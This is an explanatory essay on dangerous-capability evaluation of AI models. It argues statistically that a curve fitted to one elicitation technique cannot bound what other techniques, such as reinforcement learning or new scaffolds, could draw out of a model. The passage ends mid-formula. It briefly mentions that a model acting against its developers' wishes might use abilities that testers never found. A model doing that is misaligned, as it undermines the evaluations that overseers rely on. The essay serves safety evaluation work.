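# Why saturating curve fits miss the gains from new elicitation techniques

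## What does a curve of elicitation returns measure?

Capability elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to show what it can do. After its initial training, a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is a program that continues text. How well it then does at hacking or software engineering depends a good deal on the instructions people write, the tools they connect, the computing power they allow for each task, and any further training. Governments, AI companies and independent testers all do some of this work before they judge how dangerous a model is. The model's score tends to rise quickly at first and slowly later, so a plot of score against effort often flattens. A standard statistical fit to a flattening curve estimates the score at which it should level off. But the curve comes from one way of working with the model, and another way may produce a quite different curve, so the estimate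 may not be the model's limit.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual elicitation methods. Evaluators write prompts that push a model to plan or to split up a task. They give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. They also build scaffolds, programs around a model that give it tools, memory and repeated steps. An elicitation technique is one distinct way of doing any of this, such as step-by-step prompting or reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a model that has had only its initial training. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

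### Why a failed test settles so little

Much of the testing for dangerous abilities is used to support an inability argument, the claim that a model is too weak to cause some serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the argument into steps. A red team, people who play the attacker, works out how someone could cause the harm with the model. The team then designs easier proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real task. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (further training aimed at those tasks). For the argument to hold, the fine-tuning must also reliably bring out what the model can do, and the red team must be about as good as real users at finding dangerous strategies.

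Google DeepMind defines a level of ability at which misuse could occur and maps that level to a score on a test suite, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). If a model scores below it, the company can argue that misuse is implausible and that no mitigations are necessary. The paper adds that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the company's own testers. Other developers make similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists among those elements an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further and asks its signatories for "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability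 Evaluations* (2025).

All of this requires an upper bound on ability, but tests give only lower bounds. A success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure shows only that one attempt failed with one set of tools and instructions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they are eliciting a model's abilities as well as possible, and so cannot establish upper bounds under current methods. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of a set of memory bugs in the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2, but 71% in a single attempt with a new scaffold from a project called Naptime. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the figures that developers publish, which a third party with more compute or a better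 scaffold can exceed.

Reading the failures one by one helps to a limited extent. In its example guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) separates spurious failures, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, from "real" ones with no obvious fix, such as a model's trouble using information from early in a long session. It recommends that evaluators fix the spurious failures and leave the real ones. But METR acknowledges that a "real" failure may come from the model's own limits or from a lack of scaffolding that would take a lot of labour to build, and a transcript may look much the same in both cases. METR also described its recommendations as reasoned guesses, since it had not yet run a full evaluation using this method.

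Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluating the risk of misuse does not require an upper bound on everything a model could ever do. An evaluator has to match only what attackers could get out of the model, and may have advantages over them, such as access to fine-tuning or to a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet even this standard. They also think the standard is too weak for a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found.

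### Plateaus, ceilings and margins

An effort curve plots a model's score against the effort that evaluators spend on eliciting it. Its plateau is the observed stretch where more effort adds little. Evaluators infer a ceiling from the data with a saturating fit. They fit a function that levels off at a finite value, such as an S-shaped logistic curve or a saturating exponential (steep at the start, then ever flatter), and take that value as the ceiling. This is a technique ceiling, because all the data came from one technique. The model ceiling is the best score that any technique could reach.

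Headroom is the distance between the measured score and the model ceiling. Nobody observes it directly, so evaluators keep a safety margin between the measured score and the level they treat as dangerous. The margin has to cover gains that can come from the developer, which may keep improving the model before the next round of tests, or from outsiders, especially if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends conservative thresholds as one way to offset weak elicitation. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU Code has developers quantify a margin that accounts for gaps in their tests.

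The model ceiling is hard to define because enough further training could teach a model new abilities, and it would be odd to say that the model had them all along. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that for some protocols it is unclear whether they reveal an existing capability or create a new one. The distinction may matter less for risk assessment than for science, because a newly learned capability can still cause harm. But evaluators do need to limit which techniques count. METR's guidelines use the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". The ceiling therefore depends on who has access. If only the developer holds the weights, outsiders have to work mostly through prompts and tools. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, so the ceiling that matters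 may rise even though the model is the same.

### Tokens, labour and release dates

A saturating fit returns a ceiling for whatever lies along the horizontal axis, and published curves put quite different things there.

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and evaluators use them to measure computing at run time. A token curve holds the model and the scaffold fixed and lets each attempt run longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On most of the benchmarks, the height of the curve at a given number of tokens is the share of attempts that have succeeded by then, so the curve never falls. As a working rule for a plateau, they call growth weak if the gain over the last doubling of the budget is equivalent to less than one percentage point per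 tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points for the doubling itself. Some of their curves flatten by this rule and others are still climbing at the largest budget, and they treat weak growth as a property of their own protocol. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) includes a similar simulation of the return on tokens, which is nearly flat for one model on a set of security tasks.

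Labour is the time people spend improving a technique. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) records two to three engineer-weeks of work on each of two models, OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and little on any other, which is partly why the results are only "a reasonable lower bound". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that for a fixed model and fixed tasks, success rises steeply with the first few parts of a scaffold and then flattens. The study offers this curve as a guiding intuition, and its horizontal axis is the scaffold's complexity, which is at best a stand-in for hours of work.

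An experiment on GPT-4 shows the difference between adding tokens and adding labour. In a separate report, METR (2024) tested four scaffolds of increasing complexity, representing roughly a year's progression, on 195 tasks with 500,000 tokens per task. The agents' success had levelled off by that budget. OpenAI's further training had earlier raised GPT-4's score with METR's simplest scaffold from 5% to 30%, and work on scaffolds raised it to 38%, though this second gain was not statistically significant. METR had spent only a day or two on prompting the untuned model and thought that more work would narrow the gap between it and the tuned one. Even so, the untuned model's token curve levelled off far below the score that OpenAI's training had already achieved with the same base model.

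Charts of AI progress usually plot models by release date, so each point is a different model. METR's chart shows the length of task that models can complete, and McFadyen and colleagues' chart shows the hardest task that any model had solved by each date. If such a chart flattened, it would mean that new models were no longer much better than old ones, but it would not show how much more someone could get out of an existing model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, distinguishes two ways a paper can understate what AI can do. It can test an old model, or it can test a current one without tools or with its reasoning mode off. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts disclose whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's capability that doesn't describe the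 elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration.

### Forty days on one scaffold

Suppose an evaluator spends 40 engineer-days improving one scaffold for one model, with a fixed token budget, and measures the success rate on a test suite along the way. After e engineer-days, the success rate is 40(1 − 2^(−e/5))%, so every five days halves the remaining gap to 40%.

| Engineer-days | Success on the suite | Log-odds |
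|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 10 | 30% | −0.85 |
| 20 | 37.5% | −0.51 |
| 40 | 39.8% | −0.41 |

A saturating fit to these scores puts the ceiling at 40%, with an interval of 38 to 42%. The evaluator and the developer agreed beforehand that 60% is the level of concern.

Log-odds make it easier than percentage points to compare gains that start from different success rates. A gain of 10 points from 89% to 99% removes nearly all of the remaining failures, while the same gain from 40% to 50% removes a sixth of them. The log-odds of a success rate p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Going from 40% to 60% raises the log-odds from −0.41 to +0.41, a rise of 0.81 when calculated from unrounded values, and multiplies the odds of success by 2.25. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, the work on scaffolds raised the log-odds by about 0.36 and OpenAI's further training raised them by about 2.1. METR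 used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the rise from 40% to 60% is larger than the gain from scaffolds and well short of the gain from further training.

### The maximum over techniques

Now number the techniques that anyone might use on this model, with the evaluator's scaffold as technique 1, and write C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on for their ceilings. Combinations count too: the same scaffold around a further-trained copy of the model is another technique with its own number. An attacker is free to pick whichever works best, so the model ceiling is

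C* = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, …).

The list includes untried techniques, some of which nobody has thought of. METR's guidelines apply the same logic to the techniques an evaluator already has, and tell evaluators with several versions of an agent to use the highest-performing one.

C* is the maximum of a list that includes C₁, so C₁ ≤ C*. In the example the fit gives C₁ = 40%, so the model ceiling is at least 40%. Adding a technique to the list can raise C* but never lower it. If another scaffold levels off at 25%, C* doesn't change. If reinforcement learning on the same model levels off at 70%, C* is at least 70%, the headroom is at least 30 points, and the 20-point margin between the measured score and the level of concern was too thin. The forty days of data on the first scaffold are the same in both cases.

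The lower bound holds only if the evaluator has C₁ right. The fit may have put it too high, or the team may have tuned the scaffold to the same tasks it reports a score on, which is why METR has evaluators do their elicitation on one set of tasks and take the final score from another. The interval of 38 to 42% is meant to reflect such errors in estimating the ceiling of one technique. It doesn't account for the separate error of taking C₁ for C*. Someone who makes that error will see that 60% is 18 points above the top of the interval and put the chance of reaching it close to zero.

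The evaluator's curve is almost flat at 40%, and the level of concern is 60%. How much can she infer from the flatness about the chance that someone gets this model to 60% with some technique?

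## How well can a saturating fit find the ceiling of the method it was fitted to?

The evaluator needs the right ceiling for her own scaffold before she can infer anything about other techniques, and she could get that wrong. Suppose she had stopped after three days, with scores of 5.2%, 9.7% and 13.6%. For a saturating exponential, three scores a, b and c at equal intervals of effort give a ceiling of (b² − ac)/(2b − a − c). With her unrounded scores this comes to 40%, which is right. If the third score had been half a point higher by chance, the formula would give about 250%, an impossible success rate. If it had been half a point lower, the formula would give 24%. The curve passes exactly through her data in all three cases, so she couldn't detect the error from the quality of the fit.

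S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, have the same problem. Most research on the problem is about sigmoids, because forecasters in many fields fit them to things that grow, such as epidemics, populations and the sales of new products.

### Growth and damping

The most common sigmoid is the logistic curve, which solves the equation

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y.

Here y is the quantity that grows, y′ is its rate of change, k is the growth rate at the start and L is the ceiling. Without the bracket, the equation would be y′ = ky, which is exponential growth. The bracket is the damping term, which is close to 1 while y is small and falls to 0 as y approaches L, stopping the growth.

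To solve the equation, divide both sides by (1 − y/L)y. The left side becomes y′/y + y′/(L − y), which is the rate of change of ln(y/(L − y)), and the right side is just k. So this logarithm rises in a straight line with slope k:

ln(y/(L − y)) = k(t − t₀), which rearranges to y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

If L is 100%, the left side is the log-odds of the score. The constant t₀ is the time at which y reaches L/2. It is also the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, because (1 − y/L)y is largest at y = L/2.

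While y is far below L, the curve is nearly the exponential Ce^(kt), and L affects it only through the constant C, which also depends on t₀. Early data therefore give a good estimate of k but hardly any information about L. The table compares two logistic curves with k = 1, one with a ceiling of 1 and its inflection at time 0, the other with a ceiling of 2 and its inflection at time 0.69.

| Time | Ceiling of 1 | Ceiling of 2 |
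|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.311 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1.819 |

A typical measurement error of 0.05 would hide the difference at each of the first five times.

In principle, three exact measurements are enough to find the ceiling, since a logistic curve has only three unknowns. Banks, Ernstberger and Grove (2006), in *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals in Inverse Problems*, used error-free data from a logistic curve whose ceiling was 80, sampled while it was still below 0.5. They ran a least-squares fit from four starting guesses. Three of the fitted curves missed the data by less than 0.001 on average, and their ceilings were 6.6, 53 and 126. The fourth, which began from a poor guess, had a ceiling of 0.4, lower than some of the data. Sampling the same early stretch twice as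 densely barely changed the result. Sampling a stretch twice as long recovered the ceiling of 80, but only because the data were error-free and came from a logistic curve.

### Damping that has not started yet

Most real processes give a forecaster no such guarantee about the shape of the curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, replace the logistic damping term with a general function H, so that y′ = k·H(y)·y. All they require of H is, roughly, that it starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. One of their examples is

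H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L).

Up to y = L/2 this function equals 1, so growth is exactly exponential. Beyond L/2 it falls linearly, reaching 0 at L. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 that start from the same point are therefore identical until y reaches 0.5. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values always produce different distributions of data, so that unlimited data would determine it. In this family, L is not identifiable from data below L/2, even with infinitely many noiseless measurements.

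The kink at L/2 is artificial, and Sandberg and colleagues offer it only as a crude approximation to many real cases. But a real process can come close to it when the thing that eventually limits growth has no effect at the start. They simulated an infection in two groups, 10% and 90% of the population, which differed in immunity and incubation time. Two different settings for the groups produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then very different epidemics. New technologies can spread similarly. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if the majority behave differently, early sales carry no information about how many of the majority will ever buy.

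A suite of test tasks could also be mixed in this way. If the first weeks of work on a scaffold fix failures only on short tasks, the early part of the effort curve depends on those tasks, and the evaluator can't use it to estimate how many long tasks the same scaffold will eventually solve.

Even data that run all the way to the inflection may not be enough to find the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues drew four curves that coincide up to an inflection at a height of 0.5 and then slow down at different rates, with ceilings that work out to between 0.67 and 1. A logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling, so someone who assumed one would estimate a ceiling of 1 for all four.

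### Estimates drawn towards the present

Sandberg and colleagues cite *Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability in nonlinear biological models* (Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues, 2018) for the finding that a sigmoid growth model is at first sensitive to the growth rate k and largely insensitive to the ceiling L, and that this reverses once growth passes the inflection. The fits by Banks and colleagues show the same reversal. When they used only data from after the curve had covered 95% of the distance to its ceiling of 80, all four starting guesses gave ceilings between 78.7 and 80.5. The growth rate estimates ranged from 0.56 to 8.0, while the true value was 0.8.

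Sandberg and colleagues found that, before the inflection, estimates of a curve's ceiling tend towards twice its current value, y, and estimates of the inflection tend towards the present. For a logistic curve these are the same error, because the curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection. When they refitted the curve each day in a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection kept moving with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived, around day 20. Twice the current value is a reasonable guess, because the current value is the only scale the data provide, and if the chance that the ceiling exceeds some level x is y/x, then the ceiling is as likely to be above 2y as below it. But Sandberg and colleagues regularly saw ceilings far above 2y, and they suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound.

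Theodore Modis, a forecaster who by his own count had fitted more than 15,000 S-curves, defends the method in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) but agrees that fits generally put the ceiling too low. He says noise in the data makes this worse. To compensate, he makes several fits that weight the data points differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he says was within the error he expected. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could become dangerous would much rather overestimate the ceiling.

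Sandberg and colleagues also ran a simulation to test how much knowing the growth rate k helps. They took the values of the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 from the table above at the five times from −5 to −1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then made a Bayesian estimate of the ceiling L, treating every value from 0 to 2 as equally likely beforehand. Over 500 repeats, the mean estimate of L was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true value of k, the mean was 1.04 and the standard deviation 0.19. Knowing k helps because slow growth could come from a low growth rate or from strong damping, and a known k rules out the first explanation.

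These averages probably make the method look better than it is. At the first three times, the curve is below the noise's standard deviation, so nearly all of the information comes from the last two points. The prior is also centred on 1, the true ceiling, so an estimate that used no data would have been exactly right. Since the prior excludes any ceiling above 2, the fit could not have produced one. Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than the averages suggest, and an evaluator normally has only one.

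### Oil and epidemics

In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. He assumed that production would follow a bell-shaped curve over time, which means that the total extracted follows a sigmoid. Forecasters have predicted an imminent world peak many times since, and as Sandberg and colleagues describe, production has kept rising. Conditions were about as good as forecasters could hope for, since they had decades of data and the resource is certainly finite.

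The American forecast is a different case. Its mistake was to treat what one set of methods could extract as the limit for any method. Production did fall for decades after 1970, so the curve was a fair description of the oilfields and drilling methods of the time. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale. *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (US Energy Information Administration, 2026) reports that output reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, and credits the continued growth to better drilling productivity and efficiency in the shale basins.

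The COVID-19 pandemic produced many failed sigmoid forecasts within a few months. Sandberg and colleagues mention a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a peak that October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021, when they wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, looked at why such forecasts fail. They fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to Spanish case numbers up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the data well, but its 95% range for the following weeks included both a curve that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially. It gave a 26% chance of a peak under the measures then in force. The peak came around 18 April, after the government tightened the lockdown on 30 March. Castro and colleagues got a similarly wide spread of forecasts from simulated data with no noise,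 so they don't attribute the spread to poor Spanish data.

They also point out that a bend in the curve need not mean that growth is about to stop. A lockdown that is too weak slows an epidemic from one exponential rate to a lower one, and during the change the curve bends just as it would on the way to a peak. Similarly, an effort curve that has begun to bend may be approaching a ceiling, or it may be settling into slower growth that continues for a long time. A saturating fit has a ceiling built in either way. Some of the token curves that McFadyen and colleagues measured were still climbing at the largest budget, and for those a fitted ceiling would be mostly an assumption.

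### A close fit is no protection

Forecasters usually check a curve by how closely it matches the data they have. Sandberg and colleagues object that the data a forecast has to fill in are not missing at random, because they always come from the end of the curve. No measure of fit to the existing data can distinguish two curves that differ only beyond the last data point.

The choice of curve makes this worse. The Gompertz curve, another common sigmoid, has its inflection at about 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic. If a score's growth starts to slow at 15%, the logistic implies a ceiling of 30% and the Gompertz a ceiling of 41%, and early data may not distinguish them. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, both curves fit simulated tumour growth data very well. In *A Symmetry-based Framework for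 Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023), least-squares fits to data from one reef gave a growth timescale of 712 days with a Gompertz curve, 400 days with a logistic and 259 days with a Richards curve.

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 growth models that other researchers had recommended and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection comes. They then simulated data from known processes to test whether the usual measures would identify the right model. They concluded that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". Narrowing the choice to a class of models was easier than picking the best one. Combining the forecasts of several models tended to do better than relying on any single one, which is useful when a curve is unfinished. Combining protects against a bad choice among the models included,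 but not against a process that none of them describes.

### What a flat curve does settle

Very little of this counts against the evaluator's 40%, because she kept going until the curve was flat. Suppose another curve has a ceiling of 80% and takes ten days to halve the remaining gap, where hers takes five. Both curves start with the same slope. After five days the other curve is at 23% and hers is at 20%, a difference that might be too small to detect with a modest test suite. After twenty days they are at 60% and 37.5%, and after forty days at 75% and 39.8%.

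The formula that was so unstable after three days is much better behaved by then. If she applies it to her scores on days 20, 30 and 40, an error of half a point in the last score moves the estimated ceiling to 39.3% or 41.4%. On the plateau, estimating the ceiling is little more than taking an average. About 2,300 independent attempts would estimate a 40% success rate to within two points either way with 95% confidence, which is the width of her interval. How quickly the scaffold got there no longer matters much. *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* (2026) includes a proof of an extreme case of this. If a population fluctuates randomly around its ceiling, a histogram of its sizes determines the ceiling but contains no information about the growth rate, however long the record.

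Forecasts of real epidemics also improve once the data pass the inflection. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* repeatedly estimates the final number of cases in the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. The estimate was 223 just after the inflection in late May and 271 four days later, but from 2 June it stayed between 248 and 250. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size of the Zika epidemic in Brazil converged once the data ran slightly beyond the turning point.

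How far past the inflection the data must go depends on what the forecaster knows about the damping. If its effect is symmetric, as in the logistic curve, the ceiling is twice the height of the inflection, and data from a little beyond that point may be enough. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, derived a rule of thumb from about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and the error on each point is less than 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. For a ceiling of 40%, that is a range of 32 to 48%. The rule applies only to data that follow a logistic curve. If the forecaster doesn't know the form of the damping, it's safer to wait for the plateau.

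Sometimes a forecaster can find the ceiling without fitting a curve. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and in a simple model where everyone mixes at random, an epidemic starts to shrink once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected. R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start, so if it is 2, the fraction is half. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a blog post, argues that such reasoning can often supply the maximum even when the turning point is very hard to predict. For a success rate, the equivalent bound is 100%, which applies to every technique and is too loose to help here.

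A plateau can also end while the technique stays the same. The first wave of SARS in Toronto levelled off in late March 2003, but the epidemic began to grow again about a month later. The evaluator's scaffold might likewise improve again after a long flat stretch, for instance if her team fixed a fault that had been blocking all the long tasks. Each extra week without progress makes this less likely but never rules it out.

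Suppose, though, that she is right about her scaffold, and many more attempts narrow her interval from 38–42% to 39.9–40.1%. She now knows C₁ almost exactly, but she knows no more about C₂ or C₃ than she did before.

Modis's forecasts hold only under "natural circumstances", meaning that people go on doing the kinds of things they did during the period the data cover. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened before. They always said many times, so he told them that the trend already included it. The evaluator could not say the same of a new technique, because her forty days of data come from one scaffold, with no change of technique. Her fit forecasts only what would happen if she kept working on that scaffold.

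## Why do data from one technique say so little about the next?

Suppose the second technique is reinforcement learning on the same model, and nobody has tried it yet. Let D be the evaluator's forty days of scores. Let a be the quantities that govern how the scaffold performs, namely its ceiling C₁ and how quickly work on it raises scores, and let b be the same quantities for reinforcement learning, including its ceiling C₂. Before she started, the evaluator had some idea of how likely C₂ was to reach 60%. How should she revise that estimate now that she has D?

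### The likelihood argument

By Bayes' rule, the probability of any pair of values a and b after the data is proportional to their probability beforehand multiplied by the likelihood. The likelihood is the probability that these particular data would have come up if a and b were the true values:

p(a, b | D) ∝ p(D | a, b) · p(a, b).

All the scores in D came from the scaffold, and reinforcement learning played no part in producing them. For any given a, then, D is equally probable whatever b is:

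p(D | a, b) = p(D | a).

Assume for now that a and b are independent beforehand, so that learning one would not change her view of the other and p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The right-hand side of Bayes' rule becomes p(D | a)p(a) · p(b). The data appear only in the part that involves a, and adding up over all the values of a gives

p(b | D) = p(b).

The posterior for b, which is what she should believe after seeing the data, equals the prior, which is what she believed before.

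Suppose she initially gave reinforcement learning a 15% chance of reaching 60%. After forty days on the scaffold, her estimate of that chance is still 15%. It would stay at 15% even if she made about 920,000 attempts on the plateau, enough to narrow her interval to 39.9–40.1%. If she mistook C₁ for C*, she would put the chance below one in 10⁸⁰, because even her original interval would place 60% nearly twenty standard errors above the estimated plateau. Sandberg and colleagues use the phrase "spurious certainty" for confidence that comes from the choice of curve when the data can't supply it, and it applies here too.

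According to Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, a Bayesian can always analyse a model whose parameters the data cannot determine if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to 1. But for some quantities, the posterior will be identical to the prior. An improper prior can make things worse. If the evaluator tried to be neutral by treating every log-odds of C₂ from minus infinity to infinity as equally likely, her data would not change that prior, and she could not calculate a probability for 60%.

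Unlike the weak identification of the last section, this problem doesn't go away once the evaluator has worked until the curve is flat.

She did learn something about the model ceiling C* from the forty days. If she gave each technique an independent 15% chance of reaching 60% at the outset, the chance that at least one would was 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. Once the scaffold levelled off at 40%, only the 15% for reinforcement learning remained. The lower bound of 40% on C* is an example of what *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes as indirect learning, in which data on one quantity are informative about another because the first limits the range of the second.

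### Linked ceilings

Independence is too strong an assumption. Both techniques use the same model, and a model that does well with one will probably do well with the other. To allow for this, the evaluator can replace p(b) with p(b | a), which is what she would believe about reinforcement learning if she knew exactly how the scaffold performs. Her posterior is then

p(b | D) = ∫ p(b | a) p(a | D) da,

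an average of p(b | a) over the values of a that are still plausible. The data enter only through p(a | D). As she collects more of them, p(a | D) shrinks towards a single value, and she is left with p(b | a) at that value, however wide it is.

Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, describes the same limit and credits it to Poirier and others. In one example, a forecaster wants to know θ but knows only that it lies between φ and φ + 1. The data are noisy measurements of φ. Unlimited measurements would determine φ exactly, but θ could still be anywhere in that interval, and only the prior makes one part more likely than another. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, likewise find that data can be informative about an unidentified parameter when a conditional prior links it to an identified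 one.

A simple model treats the log-odds of C₂ as normally distributed around the log-odds of C₁, with standard deviation t. Reinforcement learning is then as likely to end up below the scaffold as above it. If the log-odds of C₁ has a standard error of s, the log-odds of C₂ has a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), which is never smaller than t. The table gives the chance that C₂ is at least 60%, which requires a rise of 0.81 in log-odds.

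| Attempts on the plateau | Interval for C₁ | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30–50% | 0.6% | 6.7% | 21.3% |
| 2,300 | 38–42% | 0.07% | 5.3% | 20.9% |
| Unlimited | exactly 40% | 0.06% | 5.2% | 20.9% |

If t is 1, even unlimited data on the scaffold lower the chance by less than half a percentage point, and the 95% range for C₂ still runs from 9% to 83%. If t is 0.25, the data help a lot, but the choice of t still matters far more than the number of attempts. With 2,300 attempts, the chance is about 300 times as high for t = 1 as for t = 0.25.

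She can't estimate t from her own data, because t measures how much techniques differ and she has tried only one. If t were 0.25, the gain of 2.1 in log-odds from OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 would be more than eight standard deviations from the middle. But that gain is probably inflated because METR had done little work on the untuned model, and a single experiment can't settle the value of t anyway. A poor prior usually matters less as data accumulate. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, a paper on partially identified models, points out that this doesn't happen when the data can't determine the parameter, and so treats a mistaken prior as more of a concern there.

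### Checks that pass either way

The evaluator's fit would pass several standard tests of a forecast. But the forty days of data have the same distribution whether C₂ is 30% or 70%, because the scaffold behaves identically in both cases. Any check she computes from those data alone is therefore equally likely to pass in either case.

The simplest check is to look at the residuals, the differences between the scores and the fitted curve. A pattern in them would mean the curve has the wrong shape for the scaffold. If there's no pattern, the curve probably describes the scaffold well.

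Cross-validation is a more demanding test. The forecaster hides part of the data, fits the rest and checks how well the fit predicts the hidden part. For example, the forecaster could hide every score after day 20. From the scores on days 0, 10 and 20, which are 0%, 30% and 37.5%, the formula in the last section gives a ceiling of 40% and correctly predicts 39.8% for day 40. The fit extrapolates successfully, but only to more days of effort on the same technique. *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018) defends leave-one-out cross-validation, which hides one point at a time, but states that it assumes future data are exchangeable with the observed data. Data are exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Swapping a score from reinforcement learning with one from the scaffold's plateau would change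 that probability, unless the two techniques had the same ceiling.

Ecologists have a similar problem. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, give the example of a lizard that spread gradually from one island to the next. Neighbouring islands have similar lizard populations and similar climates, so a statistical model can seem to predict the lizards from the climate even if the climate doesn't affect them. Testing the model on randomly held-out islands doesn't expose the mistake, because their neighbours are still in the data used for the fit. The residuals may show no pattern either, because the climate variable absorbs it. Roberts and colleagues recommend holding out whole blocks, such as a region or a period. In their simulations and case studies, this was nearly always better than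 holding out data at random when the goal was to predict new conditions. For elicitation, the natural block is a technique. An evaluator with data on five techniques could hold out each in turn and try to predict it from the other four. This test isn't possible with only one technique, because holding it out leaves nothing to fit.

Averaging several curves doesn't help either once the data reach the plateau, though it is useful before then. On the plateau, the logistic, the Gompertz and the saturating exponential all put the ceiling near 40%, so their average is also near 40%. Bayesian model averaging weights each candidate by its probability given the data. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) explains that if the true process is not among the candidates, all the weight goes to the closest one as data accumulate. Stacking instead chooses the weights that best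 predict left-out points, as *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) describes, but those points would still come from the scaffold.

Connell, Billig and Phillips (2021), in *Does Bayesian Model Averaging improve polynomial extrapolations?*, tested averaging on two functions they chose, so they knew the right answers. They fitted polynomials of several degrees to ten data points with 5% noise, for x between 0 and about 0.32, and averaged the polynomials' forecasts for larger x. One function, (½ + tan(πx/2))², rises only from 0.25 to 1.1 over the range of the data, but it reaches about 46 at x = 0.9 and goes to infinity at x = 1. The first four terms of its power series, with the exact coefficients, give 4.6 at x = 0.9. The individual polynomials and their average all failed to forecast this function, since no polynomial goes to infinity at a finite x.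 On the second, gentler function, the average's intervals were more reliable than those of the single best-supported polynomial, though some individual polynomials did as well or better.

The evaluator could try to fix this by adding a curve that follows the scaffold's path up to day 40 and then jumps to 70% when someone tries reinforcement learning. But this curve and the ordinary one assign the same probability to the data from the first 40 days, so if she gives the jump a weight of 10% beforehand, its weight is still 10% afterwards.

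### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction looks more promising, because it guarantees how often its intervals will be right without assuming anything about the shape of the curve. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès et al., 2022) explains the basic method. The forecaster fits a curve to some of the data and measures the size of its errors on n held-out points. The interval for the next point is the curve's prediction plus or minus the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and 1 − α is the desired coverage. With 19 held-out scores and a target of 90%, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 2 points, the interval is again 38 to 42%. It will contain the next score at least 90% of the time, provided that the next score is exchangeable with the held-out ones.

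Barber and colleagues also work out how much coverage a forecaster can lose when the data aren't exchangeable. If the points are independent and have equal weight, the loss is at most

n/(n + 1) · (2d − d²),

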